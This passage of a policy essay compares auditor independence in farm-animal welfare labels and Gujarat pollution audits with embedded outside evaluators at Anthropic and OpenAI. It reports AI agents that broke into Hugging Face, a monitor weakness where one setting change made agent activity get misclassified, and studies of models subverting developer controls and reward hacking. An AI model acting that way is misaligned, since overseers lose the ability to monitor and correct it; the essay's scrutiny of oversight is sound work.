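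| Early survey | 1.5% of respondents were consumers or members of the public | 43.8% called themselves members of the public (people could choose several categories) |
| Comments on the draft | 308 | 45,470, from 5,884 people and 50 organisations |
| Audit results | Selected results every year since 2016 | None known since 2017 |

The 26 percent on the American task force probably understates the industry's influence. The other members of the American committees are vets, animal scientists, milk processors and representatives of dairy cooperatives. Kuo and colleagues point out that a vet's clients may be dairy farmers, and a researcher's grants may come from the industry. But they also cite a survey of 487 American farmers in which 83 percent wanted farmers to have more say, so cooperatives may have more influence over the programme than farmers do.

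Canada's code committee hears from more outsiders and works by consensus, which should give its one animal welfare representative more influence than a single vote would. But outsiders have much less say over what auditors check, because farmers hold 15 of the 16 votes on the committee that oversees the audit programme.

The American scheme is more open. It publishes some audit results, such as the share of farms that had to correct certain faults, and posts recordings of meetings while it revises the standard. But Kuo and colleagues still couldn't tell how many farms in either country lose their market for breaking the rules.

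They also checked both sets of rules against a scientific review of calf welfare and found that the Canadian rules addressed the concerns in the review more fully. This is consistent with outsiders on a committee pushing for stricter rules, but the comparison covers three issues in two countries that differ in many other ways.

Three of the four researchers have ties to the programmes. Daniel Weary sits on the board of the Canadian council, Marina von Keyserlingk advised FARM for nine years, and Steven Roche consults for both countries' dairy bodies. They left the initial analysis to Christine Kuo, who had no such role. Dairy welfare seems to have the same shortage of independent experts as AI evaluation.

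### Who pays the certifier

American Humane's farm programme brought in more than $800,000 in 2018, much of it from companies such as Butterball and Foster Farms, according to Farm Forward. The programme covered about a billion animals, so it earned roughly a tenth of a cent per animal. Fees that small can hardly matter to a large poultry company, but losing a large client could seriously hurt the certifier.

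Farm Forward argues that American Humane therefore has a strong reason not to set standards above what its biggest clients already do. In an interview that American Humane published, the poultry producer Perdue said the programme "closely aligns with Perdue's existing practices". This fits Farm Forward's argument, but it could also be true of a company that had improved before it applied. A better sign of capture would be a rule that American Humane dropped because a client objected. The closest case on record is the programme's later decision to allow cages, and nobody has shown that fees were the reason.

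Temple Grandin, who designed the slaughterhouse scoring system, sits on American Humane's board. According to the Government Accountability Project, she has said the point is to work with large producers "so that they have at least some standards". If those producers would never join a stricter scheme, a weak standard may be the only one that covers their animals.

Animal Welfare Approved, a label run by the non-profit A Greener World, gets most of its money from grants and donations. A farm pays a $100 application fee and between $90 and $120 for an audit that costs $840 to $870, so donors cover about $750 of each audit. Farm Forward calls the label the most rigorous in America, and also the smallest. If Global Animal Partnership, with nearly 4,000 farms, subsidised its audits at the same rate, it would need about $3 million from donors for each round of audits. Animal Welfare Approved's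 growth is probably limited more by its standards than by money, because it requires farms to keep animals outdoors on pasture or range, and few large producers would do that even if the audit were free.

### Two labels that shoppers can't tell apart

Competition can weaken standards even when every auditor is honest. Suppose a strict label adds 50 cents a pound to the cost of producing chicken, and a lenient one adds 10 cents. Shoppers who understood the labels would pay 60 cents extra for the strict one and 20 cents for the lenient one. In this invented example, the strict standard can disappear if shoppers can't tell the two labels apart.

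| Cents per pound | Strict label | Lenient label |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost to the farm | 50 | 10 |
| Farm's gain if shoppers know the difference | 10 | 10 |
| Farm's gain if shoppers pay 40 extra for either label | −10 | 30 |
| Farm's gain once only the lenient label is left | – | 10 |

If each label covers half the certified chicken and shoppers can't tell the labels apart, they will pay the average, 40 cents extra, for either. Farms with the strict label now lose 10 cents a pound, so they switch. As they do, the average standard falls, and shoppers who notice pay less, until the extra price is 20 cents. The farms then make 10 cents a pound, the same as they would have made under either label with well-informed shoppers. But the chickens are all raised to the lower standard, and shoppers who wanted to pay for the better one can't buy it.

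If shoppers don't notice, they go on paying 40 cents extra and the lenient farms keep 30 cents of it. This may be closer to real life, since people in Farm Forward's survey gave almost the same answers about three quite different schemes. Bollard writes in an essay for Open Philanthropy that chicken certified by American Humane is labeled "humanely raised on family farms", and that a scheme with a more candid label could lose shoppers to American Humane.

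Farms do change labels. Western Livestock Journal's *WFCF launches RaiseWell Certified* (2026) reported that the verification company Where Food Comes From launched a new label, RaiseWell, in January 2026. Two months later, a cooperative of nearly 100 ranching families said it would adopt the label from October. The announcement, Perishable News' *Country Natural Beef Adopts RaiseWell Certified Welfare Standard* (2026), promises a standard at least as high as existing ones and recommends RaiseWell to ranchers because it "streamlines the annual audit process". Ranchers can reasonably want less paperwork, and nothing in the announcement suggests their cattle will be worse off. But Where Food Comes From owns the label and also audits farms against it, so the ranchers are customers of both the scheme and its auditor.

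The invented example depends on shoppers choosing between the labels. A supermarket that understands the difference could refuse the lenient label, and a government could make all producers use the same label so that they couldn't switch to a more lenient one. Denmark has a voluntary government label with three tiers, and Germany has passed a law requiring a five-tier label for pork.

### The dispute over Global Animal Partnership

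Global Animal Partnership began with protections against both kinds of pressure. Animal groups held half the seats on its board, and each package showed a step number, so shoppers could tell its strict standards from its basic ones. *Global Animal Partnership's 5-Step™ Animal Welfare Rating Standards* (Duncan, Park and Malleau, 2023) presents the steps as a way for farms to keep improving.

Farm Forward's *Why We Resigned from the Board* (2020) gives the group's account of how this broke down. Meat companies had taken part because activists were campaigning against them and because John Mackey, co-founder of Whole Foods, used the chain's buying power. Later, the companies threatened to leave unless the animal groups made concessions. The groups conceded, hoping to achieve more from inside, and the demands grew until there were calls to end the even split of seats. Farm Forward left in April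 2020. It also objected that Whole Foods, which sold much of the certified meat, was paying the Partnership's director.

Most of the animals in the scheme are chickens. Farm Forward says chicken producers sometimes moved from Step 1 to Step 2 but stayed there, because the scheme set no deadline for moving up and didn't guarantee them a higher price if they did. The scheme then introduced its general label with no step number, which it defends as a convenience for sellers. According to Farm Forward, every animal group on the board had advised against this. If so, holding half the board's seats gave the groups little protection, because the companies could end the scheme by leaving and the groups couldn't.

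Anne Malleau, the Partnership's executive director, disputed the claim that farms don't move up. She told reporters that the share of its cattle at Step 4, which requires pasture, had risen from 38 percent in 2012 to 70 percent. Part of that rise followed a new option that let ranchers feed grain to cattle on pasture, so some cattle may have reached Step 4 because the rules changed. Her figures cover only cattle, so they don't address the complaint about chickens. The paper Malleau wrote with Duncan and Park lists her at Whole Foods, which confirms a close connection but not who paid her.

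For years Whole Foods required the Partnership's certificate for all fresh beef, pork, chicken, turkey, lamb and goat at its meat counters. Whole Foods Market (2024) then announced that it would also accept three other programmes. It was extending its welfare rules to frozen and cured meat and to more species, such as bison and duck, and wanted to let suppliers choose the programme that best suited their farms. RaiseWell has since become the fifth option, according to Whole Foods Market. The label's owner developed it with "direct retailer input", The National Provisioner reported.

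Whole Foods weakened the Partnership when it began accepting other welfare labels, whatever their quality. A supplier that left the scheme used to lose its place at the meat counter, but now it can keep it with another certificate. The beef plants might have taken McDonald's audits less seriously if they could have chosen among five auditors. Bollard complained that Whole Foods was letting in weaker labels with better-sounding names just as the Partnership was finishing stronger rules. This is unfair to at least one of them, Animal Welfare Approved, which is stricter than the Partnership's lower steps.

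The Partnership has also delayed its rule on fast-growing chickens. Farm Forward reported in 2020 that the scheme had promised to replace all breeds with poor welfare by 2024. By the time Bollard wrote, the date was 2030. The animal groups that had stayed on the board when Farm Forward left then resigned too. Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society of the United States, left on 22 October 2025, according to a notice now at the top of its *Fast-growing ‘frankenchickens’ to be phased out under G.A.P. certification*, which had welcomed the promise. PETA's *ASPCA, Humane World End Endorsement of Deceptive Animal Welfare Labels* (2025) reports that the ASPCA and Compassion in World Farming also left.

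Humane World for Animals' *Update on our involvement with G.A.P* says that the Partnership had strayed from its mission of continuous improvement and was moving too slowly. The charity still claims some successes from its 17 years on the board, including pain relief for dairy calves when farmers remove their horn buds, and a ban on killing flocks by shutting off a barn's ventilation. It also lists a rule against the worst chicken breeds, but says the rule applies to producers "at the higher step levels".

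Farm Forward calls the latest change to the breed standard a "rollback" and says Whole Foods didn't respond to its questions about the change. In an earlier statement, Whole Foods said that no major American grocer was doing more for chickens and that it sold chicken from better breeds in every U.S. region where it operates.

PETA had given the charities another reason to resign by spending months picketing their chief executives and disrupting their events, so the resignations don't prove that the industry had captured the scheme. Bollard had predicted that Whole Foods and the big producers would gain control if the charities left. Researchers can now test this by comparing the standards before and after the resignations, but they will have to allow for the breed rule, whose deadline slipped by six years while the charities were still on the board.

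### Passing on the day of the audit

Farms usually know when the auditor is coming. Suppose workers at a farm mistreat animals on one day in ten. A single surprise visit has a 10 percent chance of falling on one of those days, and four a year have a 34 percent chance of doing so at least once. With notice, the chance is close to zero, because the manager can make sure no one mistreats animals that day. Even on surprise visits, the chance that the auditor sees mistreatment is lower than these figures, because workers will probably behave when they see an auditor in the barn.

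Certified sites have therefore passed audits and still had serious abuse. PETA filmed workers kicking, beating and throwing birds at Plainville Farms, a turkey producer that Global Animal Partnership certified at the time. Prosecutors charged former workers with 141 counts of cruelty, according to PETA. The Partnership inspects farms every 15 months, so if it kept to schedule, Plainville had passed an inspection in the 15 months before the filming. In 2015, Mercy For Animals filmed workers scalding conscious chickens at a slaughterhouse run by Foster Farms, an American Humane client.

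A missed case of abuse is weak evidence of capture, because an auditor with no ties to the farm could have missed it too. The certifier's response to footage of the abuse is stronger evidence. American Humane blamed individual workers and defended Foster Farms. RSPCA Assured expelled three farms after Animal Rising's investigation, although those farms paid it fees too. So a scheme can punish farms that pay it fees, at least when the footage is public and the charity's reputation is at stake.

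**The auditor's employer** can also create a conflict of interest. On American dairy farms, the person scoring the cows may work for the cooperative that sells the farm's milk. If the farm fails badly enough, the cooperative loses that milk. In Canada, staff of Holstein Canada score the cows, and they may already know the farmer from judging the herd as breeding stock. ASPCA's *Certification and Label Guide* describes a scheme in which brands that belong to producer groups audit some of their own suppliers' farms, and shoppers can't tell which products come from farms audited this way.

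Training doesn't remove the problem, because the same organisations often provide it. FARM trains the people who evaluate its farms. The National Agricultural Library lists companies that sell welfare audits and also certify the auditors. Better training could still help with one weakness that Kuo and colleagues describe. Both dairy programmes check many practices by asking for a written protocol, but earlier research found that some Canadian farmers write protocols only to satisfy the programme and never use them. A well-trained auditor might notice this by talking to workers or watching them, if the programme allows enough time.

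### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these cases shows what would happen if the same auditors stopped depending on the firms they check. The best evidence on that comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 a court had required the most polluting factories in Gujarat to submit a yearly audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system already had several common safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, a team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a limit similar to the one Red Tractor has for its assessors. These safeguards didn't work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for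 an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

The researchers took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that seemed to need an audit and randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
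- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year the engineers tested some of those factories too, so the researchers could compare the engineers' readings with the auditors' reported ones under both systems.

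Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut these false reports by 80 percent, to about 5 percent of readings.

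Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the factory hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore came from changing the firms' incentives to report honestly, not just from picking more honest firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and it was clear for water pollution but not for air. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to lead to punishment. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where they were only slightly over.

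The researchers tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. The experiment was also short, and the engineers who checked the auditors' work might have become friendly with them over time.

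The regulator adopted random assignment, preset fees and repeat checks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie supported the experiment, so it has an interest in reporting that the experiment made a difference. Similar ideas appear in work on AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay shouldn't depend on the result, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose the auditors or a central fund pay them.

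Farm schemes could copy much of this. A second assessor could visit unannounced a few days after an audit and score the same herd for lameness. FARM's outside verifiers already do something similar, but they give farms long notice, so some lame cows can recover or leave the herd before the visit.

Random assignment of auditors is harder to copy in a voluntary scheme. A Gujarat factory that refused its audit risked closure, whereas a farm that was assigned a strict auditor could move to another label. The reform would suit FARM better than Global Animal Partnership, because few dairy farmers can sell milk outside the programme. But the board of FARM's trade body, made up mostly of farmers, would have to agree to give up control of the audits.

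## How independent the evaluators of AI companies are

Factories in Gujarat got much more honest audits once they stopped choosing and paying their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their outside evaluators. The companies don't always pay these evaluators, but even one that takes no fee needs access to models, records and staff that only the company can provide.

### From testing models to working inside companies

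Outside evaluators used to test mainly the models themselves. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests of deception, hacking and planning laboratory work for GPT-5. Evaluators often got only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

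An early trial supports embedding evaluators inside AI companies. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. In one case, changing a single software setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, so that anyone was much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so an evaluator who could only send questions to the model would probably have missed it.

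Working on site doesn't always let evaluators investigate fully. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They got fuller records when they asked, but they couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant computer systems. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

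METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk that agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. For the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

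A joint report can cover only companies that agree to take part, and it becomes less informative if they can leave once they know the results. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could limit harm to a company's reputation by letting it withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Suppose six companies joined an assessment and the two with the worst results withdrew. A report on the other four would make the industry look safer than it was, and readers wouldn't know unless someone had announced all six names at the start. Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly named the evaluators now working with them, so it would be harder for either company to end those arrangements unnoticed.

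### What the two companies agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised employee-like access too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and has company equipment and workspace.

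The METR team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

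OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each of which has its own task:

- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.
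- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored.
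- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

These are much bigger commitments than the first trial. If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will spend about 35 times as many working weeks at OpenAI as METR's one employee spent at Anthropic in March.

Goodfire's role is harder to count as an outside check. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's role is closest to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, where an outsider provides expertise the company lacks.

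The table compares the companies' arrangements with the audits of American caged-egg farms. Neither the companies nor their evaluators make this comparison.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Caged-egg farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each Transluce employee | The trade body approves three organisations |
| Who pays | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR is a nonprofit that takes donations | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing | Farms pay fees to the scheme and pay for repeat visits |
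| What the evaluator can see | METR gets roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors get | Selected models, records and staff, with different limits for each evaluator | The barns and records, after seven days' notice |
| Who can redact or delay findings | Anthropic can redact METR's reports but can't veto them | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | The trade body needs the farm's approval to share an audit |
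| Who can end the arrangement | Anthropic could withdraw METR's access, which has no fixed end | Transluce has six weeks and Apollo four months; OpenAI decides on further access | The farm can leave the scheme |

AI evaluators are more open than egg auditors, since they will publish reports under their own names. But AI companies have more control over who evaluates them, because they can invite anyone they like, while an egg farm must accept an auditor from one of three approved organisations.

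### Who chooses and who pays

OpenAI's approval covers individual evaluators as well as their organisations. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the company can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company could use this power to keep out its toughest critics. But Charnock and colleagues point out that countries must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. Those countries can't choose which organisation inspects them, and a company's right to object to individuals is less worrying when the company can't either.

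Anthropic has published criteria for its evaluators, including that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. These may be good criteria, but Anthropic both wrote them and decides who meets them.

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced the deal, that pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding is close to what researchers tested in Gujarat and what Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI. Anthropic can't create government funding alone, but it could offer to pay into a fund that somebody else controls. Large consulting firms such as Accenture also pose a wider problem. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude an evaluator that does other significant business with the company it evaluates, and a firm that advises clients on technology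 may well want such business.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing, devices and workspace. This support is hard to avoid because an evaluator cannot bring its own copy of a secret model. It would create little financial pressure unless Transluce came to rely on the same computing for its other research.

### What evaluators can see

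Transluce writes that its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. They can also see a selection of the company's alignment tests, many records of past training and testing, and some of the documents explaining why OpenAI considers its models safe. OpenAI decides whether they get anything else. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

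Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful testing required access equal to an employee's. In November, its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepted "scoped rules of access", but called Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the deal. Accepting less access while keeping that right is reasonable for a first pilot, but less so if the company gives the same access every year and the reports keep listing the same gaps.

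The rules on talking to staff are the most restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because staff can tell evaluators what they are missing.

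OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also said that the industry has no standards for this work yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Another rule limits when Apollo can publish what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions that a team ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding the warning in the records. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Some check is sensible, because one engineer may be mistaken. But the company under evaluation decides what to confirm, even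 though OpenAI could have a different employee or its board committee confirm such remarks.

These limits were already causing problems by early December. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left it unable to answer its main questions, including whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against its developers. An inconclusive report would be better than a reassuring one based on too little evidence, as long as readers don't take "found no subversion" to mean that there was none.

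Charnock and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to give evaluators any information they asked for or tell them a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators would start with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, which is roughly what Anthropic says it gives METR. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of this, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

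### Redactions and delays

Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Three weeks later, METR published a major assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The terms were broader and let Anthropic redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

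That reason has some merit, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had sped up its research might help its rivals do the same, and METR's own concern was the risk from such acceleration. But it also gives Anthropic grounds to withhold evidence that outsiders would need to check METR's conclusions. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, although some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably support more than one interpretation. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, even though another expert might have judged differently.

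METR still challenged one of Anthropic's public statements. In an August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the unpublished version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's best estimate was just under 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

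Anthropic's statement was true if the factor was 1.97. But its safety framework has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which also means doubling the speed, so "not yet" could make the company sound much further from the threshold than it was. In Gujarat, the many readings just below the legal limit were a sign of false reporting. A single figure just below 2 does not suggest that, but it shows why outsiders need to see the number and its uncertainty as well as the conclusion.

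**OpenAI's evaluators** face other limits. Apollo writes that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap is serious because, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before a release. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its users, the full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public wouldn't learn of it from Transluce.

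Evaluators can also take complaints about access and redactions to the same committee, either after raising them with OpenAI's staff and executives or directly if that route is inadequate. This lets them appeal above the managers whose work they are examining. But the committee is still part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so Charnock and colleagues would eventually send serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

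Companies may also want to delay bad news. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September included time to fix a problem before publication. This makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it also lets a company announce the problem and the solution together, which sounds much better than the problem alone. A fixed maximum delay would keep most of the security benefit and stop a company from putting off publication indefinitely by claiming that a fix was nearly ready.

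### Findings the companies would not have chosen

METR had criticised Anthropic before METR got desks at the company. In May 2026 it published a review of one part of Anthropic's February Risk Report. That part argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

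Much of the criticism concerned a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR also objected to the reasoning, because AI could greatly speed up research, and so add to the danger, before it could do all of the work alone.

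METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

It then published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Readers can therefore see the original report's problems even if Anthropic corrects them.

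Anthropic gave METR far more access five months after this review, which is the best evidence so far against the suspicion that a company will drop an evaluator who criticises it. METR's November report was also uncomfortable for Anthropic, since NPR reports that it led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But in May METR agreed with the company's conclusion, so its criticism gave no one a reason to withdraw a model. A harder test would be a finding, published just before a launch, that the model was too dangerous to release.

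Nobody can yet judge OpenAI's new evaluators in the same way, because Transluce's six weeks began only in early December and Apollo's pilot is still running. Both have at least disclosed unwelcome facts about their access. Apollo, for example, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot.

### Dependence without a fee

S. E. Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it can't be, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

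METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour, but thinks it would probably have to decline the work if it were held to the independence rules for accountants. Kalkar and colleagues have the same worry about evaluators in general. Friendship might make an evaluator slower to suspect deceit, or less willing to embarrass someone they see regularly. It might also give the evaluator information that a stranger wouldn't hear, although the evaluator can use it only if the company's rules allow.

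Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account but doesn't remove them. METR has published criticisms under its own name, which counts in its favour. But readers can't tell when an evaluator has softened a criticism or left it out, so a few tough reports can't show that friendship never affects what evaluators write.

Gyges's complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners are there by law, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave. Anthropic's evaluators have a similar position inside the company, but without the legal powers. Charnock and colleagues list other American industries where the law requires onsite inspection, including nuclear power and meat production. Government inspectors work in a slaughterhouse whether or not the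 plant wants them, unlike the auditors that McDonald's sent.

Losing access to a company could hurt an evaluator more than losing a fee. A nonprofit might replace the money with donations, but donors can't provide a leading AI company's internal records. The evaluator's reputation may also come to depend on those records, because its reports are valuable partly for including information nobody else has seen. Short pilots make this dependence worse. Transluce will be writing its first report while the details of its next, broader assessment are still unsettled, much as an auditor in Gujarat wrote each report with next year's contract in mind.

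A company also has something to lose by dropping an evaluator. If Anthropic, which has told investors and the public that safety matters to it, removed METR after a harsh report, journalists and Anthropic's own staff would notice. This protection depends on publicity, so it works better for a large, named arrangement than for a single data request that a company quietly refuses.

**Staff who move from evaluators to AI companies** could create another tie. An evaluator who hopes to work for the company next year may not want to annoy its managers. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised, and senior auditors face a similar wait before taking a senior financial post at a client. Charnock and colleagues suggest waiting periods mainly to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a company's competitors. To protect independence,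 the waiting period would also have to cover jobs at the company the person evaluated.

OpenAI's protocols include waiting periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. The field has few experts, and people may refuse to become evaluators if long waiting periods shut them out of the rest of the industry.

A whole organisation can also move from evaluating AI companies to working for one. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable outside OpenAI. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is quite independent. But OpenAI could make another offer, and the owners of any evaluator would have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

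Donors can create similar ties. If a donor to an evaluator owned shares in an AI company, a harsh report on that company could cost the donor a lot of money. The evaluator could still truthfully say that it took nothing from the company. A rule against company payments would not cover this, so evaluators would also need to disclose their large donors and what those donors own.

### The White House accord

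In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord had no dates until December, when the government's AI task force agreed on some with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

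None of these five commitments specifies who may serve as an auditor, what the auditor must be allowed to see or whether anyone will publish the findings. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December with a firm that begins in the spring and reports only to the company's managers. Illinois's law is much more specific about what an auditor may see and what the company must publish.

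The board committees may also have little to review. A company that hires its first auditor on December 31 will have had an auditor for only a month when its committee is due to meet. OpenAI's committee should have more to review because Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January, although a full report may take longer.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. He thinks the agreements may well fulfill the accord. The government's pledge may therefore have given OpenAI an easier standard than the one its chief executive had set. The accord could still improve oversight of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX if they would otherwise have had no outside auditor. All four took on the same deadline as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the first evidence will be whom they hire and what terms they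 publish.

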